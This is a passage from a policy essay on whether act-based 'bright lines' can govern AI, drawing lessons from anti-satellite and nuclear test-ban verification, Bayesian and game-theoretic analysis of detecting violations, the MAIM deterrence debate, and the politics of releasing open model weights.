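The United States tried this with anti-satellite weapons. A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile is launched from Earth to destroy a satellite, usually by crashing into it. Diplomats have found such weapons very hard to define. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they need the same rocket motors, guidance and control systems as interceptors built to stop ballistic missiles. A satellite can be an easier target than a ballistic missile, since it follows a predictable path and rarely has decoys. In 2008 the United States destroyed one of its own reconnaissance satellites with an SM-3, a missile defence interceptor. A ban on every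 missile able to destroy a satellite would have covered a good deal of missile defence.

Weapons in orbit are no easier to define. The Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026) describes a Chinese satellite that grabbed a dead satellite in 2022 and towed it out of the way. A spacecraft like that could presumably do the same to someone else's working satellite. China and Russia have for years promoted a draft treaty against placing weapons in space. Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test* reports that the United States has rejected it, arguing that it would not deal adequately with missiles launched from the ground and that nobody could verify it.

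In November 2021 Russia blew up one of its old satellites, creating at least 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter, according to Asia Times' *US aims to ban anti-satellite missile tests* (2022). Five months later, the White House's *New U.S. Commitment on Destructive Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Testing* (2022) promised that the United States would not conduct such tests and invited others to promise the same. The commitment limited an act, testing the missiles, without restricting who could own them.

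In December 2022, the UN General Assembly adopted *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), a non-binding resolution that calls on all states to make the same commitment, which it describes as "an urgent, initial measure". Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, used official statements and interviews with diplomats and experts to study why states voted as they did. Australia, Canada, Japan and others liked what they called a capability-neutral approach, which limits what people do with a technology but leaves them free to develop it. The European Union argued that rules on behaviour were the most practical way forward because so many space systems have both civilian and military uses. People who favour act-based lines for AI reason in much the same way.

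The resolution passed by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. But of the four states that had destroyed a satellite with a direct-ascent missile, only the United States voted in favour. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge themselves, but most of them had no such missile to test. A Philippine official told Sooi that the states with the capability should be the ones to declare a moratorium.

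Three words in the commitment limit what it covers. "Direct-ascent" leaves out weapons already in orbit. "Destructive" leaves out practice shots that hit nothing, and Russia had fired its Nudol missile at empty points in space several times before the 2021 test, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. "Test" may be the weakest because it depends on why someone fired the missile. Russia objected that nobody had defined an anti-satellite test, and a Russian expert asked Sooi whether anyone would be ready to distinguish one from a missile defence test. A Chinese expert pointed out that the United States had never called its 2008 shot a test, describing it instead as an emergency measure to protect people on the ground. The expert thought the United States could do something similar again.

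Switzerland suggested banning any use of anti-satellite capabilities that produces debris. That would have been a better line, because whether there is debris doesn't depend on what the state that fired the missile calls the event. For AI, this is an argument for defining an act by its visible effects and avoiding words that depend on purpose.

The limit seems to have held so far. No destructive direct-ascent test has come to light since Russia's in 2021. The *2025 Space Threat Assessment* (2025), from the American think tank CSIS, found none in the year it covered. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) found that states at war were using only non-destructive methods against satellites, such as jamming.

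It is hard to say how much of this is due to the pledge. China, the United States, India and Russia each destroyed one satellite in this way between 2007 and 2021, or four in fifteen years. If such events came at random at that rate, a five-year spell without one would occur about a quarter of the time. The longest gap in that period, the eleven years between the American shot in 2008 and the Indian one in 2019, came before any pledge.

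States may also have little to gain from these tests. The Federation of American Scientists argues that they can check their missiles through missile defence trials and simulations, while a destructive test makes it obvious who was responsible and leaves debris that threatens their own satellites. The Chinese expert similarly told Sooi that states which have already shown they can destroy a satellite have no technical reason to do it again. He thought the remaining use for a test was to show resolve when a state's security is under severe threat, and that the United States wanted to take that option away from others. Russia and Iran complained that the rule would favour states that already had the weapons. A leading AI developer that offers to give up an act it no longer needs should expect the same suspicion from less advanced rivals.

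The comparison with anti-satellite tests probably makes act-based lines for AI look better than they are in one respect. Destroying a satellite is harmful in itself, because the debris threatens everyone's spacecraft whatever the state intended. China's 2007 test destroyed a weather satellite at an altitude of more than 860 kilometres and left some 3,000 pieces of debris. The Secure World Foundation counts 2,773 catalogued pieces still in orbit from all four countries' tests. But an AI system that copies itself or pays a bill unsupervised usually harms nobody, and people want to stop it mainly because of what could follow.

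The ban on tests has done much less to prevent an arms race in space, if that was its purpose. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it had weapons in orbit, without describing them. The Pentagon has since confirmed that China tested a weapon of its own about 200 miles up in late October. CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* cites a Reuters report that the weapon was designed to strike satellites with a projectile and that the test created no dangerous debris field. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says China Tested Space Weapon in Low-Earth Orbit* adds that nobody has established whether it hit anything, and that the Chinese embassy in Washington said it was unaware of any test. China had never made the pledge, but even a state that had could have tested a weapon from orbit without breaking it, because the pledge covers only missiles launched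 from Earth.

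## What it takes to observe an act

In the earlier invented case, the engineer turned off the requirement that a person approve each new server. This was a discrete act, but it took him a few seconds and nobody outside the company would have noticed. Anti-satellite tests, by contrast, are easy to observe because anyone with good radar can count the debris, yet the United States could still describe its own 2008 shot as an emergency measure.

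So an act can be yes-or-no and still be hard for a rival to observe. "Observing" it covers five separate questions:

- Does anyone outside detect the act at all?
- How soon do they detect it? Finding out after five years may be no better than never finding out.
- Who detects it? An intelligence agency may be certain and still unable to convince other countries without exposing its source.
- Can they attribute it to a particular state, company or person?
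- Can they tell whether it was intended?

Outsiders can't observe a discrete act if it leaves no trace outside the building where it happens, or if the trace looks like ordinary business. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An act that outsiders can observe is still deniable if the trace doesn't show who was responsible. If the weights of a secret model turned up on a public website, any government could download them, but the weights wouldn't show whether the company had published them, an employee had leaked them or a thief had stolen them.

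### How often cheating has to come to light

The ten-year example near the start of this reference assumed that a victim always notices cheating eventually. Suppose instead that each violation has only some chance of being discovered. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

Keeping the agreement is worth c to each side in each period. A side that cheats gets an extra g that period. Each side cares less about later periods, so it values each one at δ times the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. If one side cheats, the other finds out with probability d. If it finds out, cooperation ends for good, and both get nothing from the next period onwards.

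A side that always complies gets c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Of this, δc/(1 − δ) lies in the future. A side that cheats once gains g straight away but loses that future value with probability d. Complying therefore pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

dδc/(1 − δ) ≥ g, which means d ≥ g(1 − δ)/(cδ)

The condition is the same for a side that plans to cheat in every period until someone catches it. With c = 1, g = 2 and δ = 0.9, d has to be at least 0.22, so monitoring that caught only one violation in four would be enough. Less favourable assumptions soon change that:

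| Assumption | Lowest detection probability that makes restraint pay |
|---|---|
| Basic case: c = 1, g = 2, δ = 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Cheating adds 5 instead of 2 | 0.56 |
| Cooperation ends ten periods later than in the basic case | 0.64 |
| In one period in ten, a false alarm ends cooperation with a side that complied | 0.52 |
| The future counts for less: δ = 0.7 | 0.86 |
| The future counts for less still: δ = 0.6 | Even certain detection is not enough |

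For AI, the last two rows are probably the most worrying. A government that expects the race to end in a few years has little reason to value cooperation afterward, and better monitoring can't make up for that.

The calculation leaves out irreversible acts. If one violation brings a lasting lead, the violator keeps that lead even after the agreement collapses, so only detection beforehand would help. The calculation also assumes that the victim responds. The strategist Fred Iklé argued in 1961 that the political and military consequences of detection determine whether the violator gains overall. A victim that still values the rest of an agreement may prefer to ignore the violation.

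### How much to believe an alarm

Monitors rarely see a violation directly. They see a possible sign of one, such as a tremor or a jump in a data centre's electricity use, and have to work out how likely it is that someone cheated. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule if they know how common violations are and how often the monitoring is wrong.

Suppose a violation happens in 5% of periods, and monitoring raises an alarm for 90% of violations and in 10% of periods without one. In 1,000 periods, the 50 violations will produce 45 true alarms, and the other 950 periods will produce 95 false ones. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are genuine. If the false-alarm rate falls to 1%, there are about 9.5 false alarms, and the share that are genuine rises to 83%.

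Catching every violation would help much less, raising the 32% only to 34% if the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%. A second alarm from a separate instrument would raise the 32% to 81%, provided the two instruments don't make the same mistakes.

The 5% violation rate in this calculation is an assumption, and a suspicious government will start from a higher figure than a friendly one. A careful cheat can also act when monitoring is poor, or set off harmless alarms until people stop paying attention. Even with a probability in hand, a government still has to decide whether to respond. If the suspected act can't be undone, waiting for a second alarm may take too long. But a government that responds to a 32% chance will punish an innocent party in about two of every three cases.

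### A limit on size and a ban on the act

Nuclear testing offers a comparison because governments have tried both limiting the size of test explosions and banning them entirely.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, divides the monitoring of underground tests into three tasks. Seismologists have to detect that something shook the ground, identify it as an explosion rather than an earthquake, and, if the treaty limits the size of tests, estimate its size. According to the study, governments usually assume, as a cautious working hypothesis, that a rival would cheat if it were confident of not getting caught.

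In early 1963, when the superpowers were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley recounts that the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty reached that year did not ban underground tests.

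The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Tests that large were easy to detect and identify, but estimating their size was "remarkably contentious", according to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the late 1980s.

One reason was that the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. Evernden and Marsh (1987) said in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that a failure to allow properly for such differences had inflated estimates of Soviet tests and led to incorrect claims of cheating. The Heritage Foundation criticized the treaty in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, citing an uncertainty of a factor of two, which meant that a legal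 test at 150 kilotons would occasionally look like 300. An error of that size could also hide a real violation.

Bomb designers could not predict yields exactly either. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* describes a provision for one or two slight, unintentional breaches of the yield limit each year. This was a sensible way to handle accidents, but each side had to judge whether a breach was slight and unintentional.

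The two countries made progress when they gave each other access to their test sites. In the Joint Verification Experiments, described in a fact sheet by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), nuclear experts from both sides compared ways of measuring yield. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used distant seismic readings to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion of 14 September 1988. This was very close to the figure from instruments at the site, and they took it as support for earlier findings that the Soviet Union had complied. Even so, their uncertainty was a factor of 1.28 at the 68% level, or roughly 88 to 145 kilotons. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than sixteen years after the two governments signed it, according to the Arms Control Association.

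The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead bans the act of setting off a nuclear explosion. An advisory group to the treaty's organisation stressed that all signatories share a "zero-yield" understanding, which rules out any nuclear explosion, however small (CTBTO, 2019). So nobody needs to work out whether an explosion reached 140 or 160 kilotons.

Floyd (2026) points out in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the organisation's monitoring network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Five hundred tonnes is about 3% of the Hiroshima explosion. The network might not recognise a smaller test, and governments are now arguing about an event of this kind.

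### The disputed event of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the seismic signal by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. He also said the Chinese military hid its tests because it knew they violated its commitments (official text of the speech in DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*).

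Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on that date. Eleven days later, Floyd (2026) added that the network had picked up two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart and far below the 500-tonne level, and that its data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

American officials were much more certain. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, who saw "very little possibility" that the magnitude 2.75 event was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, agreed that the ratios between different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he could neither confirm nor deny a test. China called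 the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own tests. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis from the Polish institute PISM, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the claim by mid-February.

The experts could disagree in good faith if they started with different estimates of how likely a secret test was. Suppose, for illustration, that an explosion was four times as likely as an earthquake to produce such a signal. An expert who had put the chance of a secret test at 5% would raise it to 17%, while one who had put it at 50% would raise it to 80%. American officials may also have unreleased intelligence, but other governments can't check it.

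Attribution is the easiest of the five questions in this case, since only China could have set off an explosion at its own test site. Intention would also be fairly clear if China used a cavity to muffle the signal. The dispute is mainly about detection, and the public accusation came more than five and a half years after the event. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, which might settle such disputes, but they are unavailable until it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that the United States and China have signed the treaty without ratifying it, and that Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

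The argument over China's suspected nuclear tests continues. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report from September that the United States and China had been holding quiet talks amid these doubts. The United States has also set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled nuclear tests, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

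On the whole, the ban on the act has worked better than the limit on size. Nobody disputes that North Korea tested, whereas under the 150-kiloton limit countries could argue over whether a test they had all detected was too large. The comparison is a little unfair to the older treaty, because its parties did eventually let inspectors in. But the ban has a threshold too, because instruments can't reliably detect tests below a certain size. The Office of Technology Assessment expected this in 1988 and argued that a complete ban could still be worthwhile if its benefits outweighed the significance of any undetected violations.

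That argument is harder to make for AI. The bomb tests that are hardest to detect are also the smallest, and a state generally learns less from them. But turning off an approval step takes the same few keystrokes whether the model is weak or extremely capable.

### Watching a rival's AI projects

Most of the debate about observing AI projects concerns the proposal to threaten them with sabotage, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Mazarr objected to this proposal that there would be no obvious threshold for an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. To do so, the rivals have to notice the bid in time.

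*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, gives four reasons to doubt that they would. First, the things outsiders can count, such as chips and data centres, may be poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American competitors. Second, a breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it. Third, the work is spread over many companies and sites. Fourth, spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so it could itself cause a crisis.

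Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new AI design that didn't need an unusual amount of hardware.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to AI development, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the line itself: a rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing it, and others must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Hendrycks had suggested fully automated AI research as a line. MIRI objects that companies approach it gradually, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack.

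It also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage will force rivals to accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it could see only with those inspections. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. These activities are easier to see, but limiting them would also delay a good deal of harmless AI.

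Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to the critics that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. This is a fair argument against the idea that states could avoid the problem by rejecting MAIM, but it doesn't show that a state could see well enough to carry out the threat wisely.

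They add that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. This example is of limited help with automated AI research, because outsiders may not know whether the event has happened. If the power grid goes down, everyone knows, and only the American response is uncertain.

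Hendrycks and Khoja note that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also say that the threat of sabotage works even if nobody can tell who carried it out. That seems right, since a company that expects to lose its work has a reason to be cautious whoever the saboteur is. But the saboteur still has to work out whether it has chosen the right target.

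Relying on espionage is awkward because, as Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, security at the main AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out non-state thieves but weak enough for rival governments to see in and interfere. Any company that improved its security for good reasons could upset this balance.

### Proposed ways to verify an agreement

Cooperation could provide some information that spying can't. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification, which would confirm where advanced chips are, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, describes a fuller scheme in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computing. Failing to declare such a run would be a violation. The scheme is meant to give each side warning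 and doesn't cap capability.

Companies would keep records of how they used their chips, in a form that shows any later changes. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if the records didn't match. The chips might eventually use cryptography to confirm what kind of work they had done without revealing the details.

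This design turns a matter of degree into something closer to an act. Failing to declare the run is already a breach, so nobody has to decide how capable the resulting model is. The parties would still have to agree on the compute threshold, and on how to add up a run split between several companies or countries. Like any compute threshold, it would also become outdated as training methods improve and as some newer models gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, which needs no new training run.

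Daley mainly warns that the difficulties make one another worse. The records that show compliance can also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips or how a laboratory runs its experiments. A government that fears this will share less. The other side then doubts more and asks for more access, and politicians who dislike the agreement can present every remaining doubt as proof that it can't work. He therefore wants monitoring that reveals whether a state complied and as little else as possible, and that lets the inspected state check what the monitors collected. Researchers have tested ways of limiting disclosure on six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that these methods would work against a hostile state.

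He also proposes that both countries test the methods together before their positions harden. Seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades, and he thinks that is too long for AI. The monitoring itself must also be fast, because discovering a forbidden run after someone has trained the model and copied it gives no warning.

This kind of monitoring tracks chips and electricity. Letting an AI agent act without approval may require little of either, and a record of what the chips computed wouldn't necessarily show whether a person had approved the agent's action.

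## Releasing model weights

Publishing a model's weights is visible to outsiders because the developer wants other people to find the file, whereas turning off an approval step leaves no trace outside the company. Publishing the weights is also one of the hardest decisions about a model to undo.

A developer that offers its model through a website keeps the weights on computers it controls. Every request passes through its software, so its staff can look for misuse, ban a user, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on a machine the developer can't monitor. If the developer later takes the file down, everyone who downloaded it still has a working copy and can pass it on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes the developer's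 loss of these controls as permanent.

Some safeguards remain when a developer releases a model's weights, because the model's training to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights. But anyone who has the weights can change them, and AISI finds that people can often reverse this training easily. Refusals barely hindered AISI's own hacking tests of recent open models.

A developer can also try to keep dangerous skills out of a model. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the Chinese company Tencent removed hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that its competitor Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The founder of a Chinese AI safety firm called this a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but said that no method can eliminate a model's risk. If a developer publishes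 the weights and then finds that it missed something, it can't recall them.

### Where release begins

The view that release is a spectrum comes largely from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which sets out six levels of access:

- Fully closed: outsiders can't use the system and may not know that it exists.
- Staged: the developer releases the system in steps. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.
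- Hosted: people use the model through a website or app, as with ChatGPT.
- Through an API, a connection for other companies' software: customers can build on the model and sometimes adapt it, but the weights stay with the developer.
- Downloadable: users get the weights, though perhaps not the training data or other components.
- Fully open: all the components are public.

These levels don't all measure the same thing. Staging is about timing, and Solaiman treats the choice between public access and access for selected people as a separate decision. But the scale has one clear break, because a developer can withdraw a model it offers only through an app or an API but can't reverse a release once users have downloaded the weights.

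This break comes before public download, when the first copy of the weights leaves the developer's control. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to take. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion had also leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, let people use a hosted version. Solaiman considers restricted downloads unreliable because researchers share things with each other and the developer can't fully monitor them, though she thinks the restriction is still some barrier.

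Several other cases fall between an app and a public download:

| Case | Who else has the weights? | Can the developer undo it? | Would a rival government notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an app or API | Nobody | Yes, by ending access | Yes, if the service is public |
| Download for approved researchers | The researchers, and anyone they share with | No | Probably |
| Copy on a customer's own servers | The customer | Only if the customer cooperates | Perhaps not |
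| Theft | The thief | No | Perhaps not, and the developer may not notice either |
| Leak to a public website | Anyone | No | Yes, but it may not learn who was responsible |
| Second model trained on the first one's outputs | Nobody | No | Only with difficulty |
| Public download | Anyone | No | Yes, almost at once |

Negotiators who wanted a line here would have to choose between banning public downloads and banning any outside copy of the weights. A ban on public downloads would be easy to check, but it would permit copies for customers and researchers, any of which could leak. Banning all outside copies would come closer to the point after which a release can't be undone, but it would forbid some ordinary business and be much harder for outsiders to check.

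Governments have recently had to define the release of model weights, and they began with different definitions. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Under the order, access to a hosted model counted as an export (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department had revoked the order by early July, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen.

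China's commerce ministry proposed AI export rules on 16 October. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that under the draft, foreigners could still use restricted Chinese models through apps and websites. Deploying such a model overseas would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own servers there might get a licence automatically. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's guide to the draft, explains that the rules depend on both how a model goes abroad and what it can do.

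Neither government's first move suggests that everyone sees publishing weights as the obvious place for a limit. In one of Schelling's matching games, where players win by making the same choice without communicating, the two governments would have lost. The comparison is a little unfair, because the American order concerned foreigners' access to two particular models and had nothing to do with public release. The two positions are also closer now that Washington has revoked the order.

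The Chinese draft is unclear even about public downloads, which ought to be the simplest case. While the draft is under review, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Unlike a sale, a public download has no buyer or contract. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, and suggests that this may refer to open releases. In late November, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the range of activities that companies must register as unsettled.

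Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A ban on releasing weights would not prevent it, because it needs only the answers that a hosted model gives its users. It produces an imitation of the original model, and the imitation's developer needs its own computers and staff. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that companies guilty of theft by distillation could face sanctions, but Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have not yet punished any.

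### A routine act

Solaiman surveyed systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end of her scale, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the summer of 2026, has at least two trillion parameters, more than 300 times the six billion in Solaiman's comparison. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's latest releases were among the strongest open models in late 2026.

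Closed models are still ahead of open ones, and researchers usually express the gap as the number of months since a closed model first did as well as today's best open one. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated this gap in May 2026 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. AISI measured it for hacking, using 70 short tasks and a smaller number of simulated networks. A complete attack on one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

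| Comparison | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capabilities index, average since January 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate on the same index | 3 months (7 points) |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
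| AISI, simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |

These figures are rough. Kimi K2.6, an open model, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days apart in April 2026. They scored 151.6 and 159.4 on Epoch's index, but Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though the outside services that run open models for private tests may lower their scores.

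AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open models would soon match the large gains in hacking that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made that April. The next strong open model, Kimi K3, didn't match them. AISI and its American counterpart tested it together and found it better at offensive hacking than any earlier open model but well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

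This history makes publishing weights a poor bright line because, as with unsupervised agents, rivals have no long record of restraint to break. In AISI's tests, which go back to 2023, the most capable model at hacking has always been closed, and people would certainly notice if a company published the weights of the best one. But companies have a commercial reason to keep their best models closed, and which model is best changes every few months, so this narrower record is little evidence of anyone's willingness to hold back.

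A few companies have recently begun to restrict access to their models more deliberately. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive security work. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, which usually publishes the weights of its Qwen models, launched the latest flagship without them. If such decisions became common, they could set a precedent.

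### The case for openness

Criminals may be able to misuse an open model even if its release made no one less safe. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) proposed judging releases by marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people already face from closed models and older tools such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the method in six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, assesses how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences handle it, presents evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

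Kapoor and Bommasani found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed this, whether they dealt with disinformation, biological weapons or scams. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, similarly concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights at that time, but it recommended that the government watch for new dangers.

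Models have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This shows that misuse happens, but estimating the marginal risk would also require knowing how many of those attacks the hackers could have carried out with a closed model or no model at all.

If releases are judged by marginal risk and each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last public one, every release passes while the total danger keeps growing. But once a strong model is public, banning another of the same strength achieves very little. A ban would therefore be most useful before the first release at a new level of capability, which would make a rule meant to avoid capability levels depend on them.

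A ban on releasing model weights would give up the benefits of openness. AISI, which warns about the risks, also notes that customers can keep their data on their own machines, that the provider can't change or discontinue a model they depend on, and that some safety research needs access to the weights. Open models can also be much cheaper. A long hacking test that cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would have cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. This matters a lot for defenders, because a small firm that Anthropic hasn't given access to Mythos Preview has to protect its network with whatever it can get and afford.

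Another argument for releasing weights is political. Solaiman describes the fear that a few rich companies will control how AI develops as one of the most prominent reasons for giving others access. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* extends the worry to governments, which could more easily interfere with people's access to information if everyone depended on a few closed services. It argues that restricting open models currently endangers innovation and liberty more than the models endanger security. The capability jumps of April 2026 make that harder to accept for hacking, but a ban on all releases would also cover many models that criminals would have no use for.

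Many of the people making these arguments have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote a letter, which Microsoft and Palantir co-signed, urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open weights. HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* points out that open models widen the market for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that sufficiently capable open models could help people develop biological weapons.

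### Who would pay for a ban

A ban on releasing weights would hurt China's AI companies far more than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese companies have given up some revenue by publishing their models to win users and trust abroad, and ChinaTalk calls this openness their "secret sauce". OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their business model and lose their cheapest competitors. An American proposal to stop releasing weights would therefore meet the same suspicion as the American pledge on anti-satellite tests.

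A ban would also burden companies outside China. American companies such as Airbnb use Alibaba's Qwen models, and *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty that even China's draft rules create for businesses in India. Beijing would presumably want something in return for a ban, perhaps easier access to the advanced chips its companies lack.

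The United States isn't currently asking for a bright line on releasing model weights. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that in August 2026 the administration left American open-weight models out of its voluntary tests of new systems. Xinhua, China's state news agency, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the government might still review such models later if they made a breakthrough. In November a White House official described the administration's policy on open-weight models as "strong support".

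American officials are more concerned about Chinese open models. The administration has considered requiring companies to disclose publicly that they use them, and two Republican House committee chairs want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using them. Both ideas depend on where a model comes from, and neither would stop anyone from publishing one.

China's position is less clear. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. The draft rules of October slightly favoured control. They would require a licence to export the weights of a model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several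 measures. But the ministry also promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports.

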